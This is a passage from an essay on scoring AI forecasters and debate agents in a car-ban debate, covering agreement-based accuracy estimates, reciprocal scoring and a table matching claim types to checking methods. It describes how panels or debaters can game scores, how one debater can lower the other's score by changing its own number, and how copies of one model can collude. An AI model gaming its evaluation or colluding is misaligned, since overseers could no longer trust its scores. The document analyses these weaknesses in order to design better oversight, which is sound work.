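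Ai and colleagues' own methods did better than majority voting on several datasets. Some of these methods estimate each model's accuracy from its agreement with the others, without knowing any of the correct answers. If two equally accurate models make independent errors on yes-or-no questions and agree 68% of the time, each must be right about 80% of the time, provided that both are better than chance. But if the models share all their errors, they will always agree, and the same calculation will put their accuracy at 100%. Ai and colleagues extend their theory to models with correlated errors, but the analyst would still need to know how strongly the errors are correlated.

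Reciprocal scoring is simpler and suits probabilities better. The analyst forms two panels and asks each forecaster to predict the other panel's median forecast. If both panels are careful and well informed, the best way to predict the other panel's median is to work out the right answer.

Suppose the second panel's median for the twenty-year claim is 35%. A forecaster on the first panel who said 40% gets a squared error of 0.0025, and one who said 70% gets 0.1225. If 70% was the better estimate and both panels made the same mistake, the only person who avoided it gets a worse score. A forecaster who knows about the mistake can therefore score better by repeating it. The panels can also agree to answer 50% to every claim, which gives everyone a perfect score without assessing any of them.

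Debaters should not be scored against each other in this way. B could lower A's score by changing its own number, and two copies of one model could easily predict each other's answers without any information about shops. A panel of different models that have not been assigned a side in the debate would be a better standard. Mixing in unmarked seeds would penalize lazy agreement, though it would not reveal an error that occurs only in the distant claims.

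The table matches the main kinds of claim in the car-ban debate to the methods that suit them.

| Type of claim | Example | Methods | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolves soon | Vacancy within two years | Seeds, then a proper score when the figures arrive | Slants, until the figures arrive |
| Distant outcome | Shop takings in twenty years | Seeds from old street closures, coherence checks, a neutral panel with reciprocal scoring | Changes with no precedent, errors the whole panel shares |
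| Option not taken | Takings if the council had rejected the ban | Seeds from streets closed by lot, coherence checks | Ways in which this city differs from the experiments |
| Many separate pieces of evidence | Most similar towns gained trade | Prover-estimator debate, or random checks of the evidence | A bad rule for drawing the conclusion, evidence that is not independent |
| Long chain of necessary steps | A traffic model's forecast | A check of every step | Wrong assumptions that every step shares |
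| Opinion with no comparable cases | The ban will change the city's character | Several different models' forecasts, shown to the judge without weights | Shared error and collusion |
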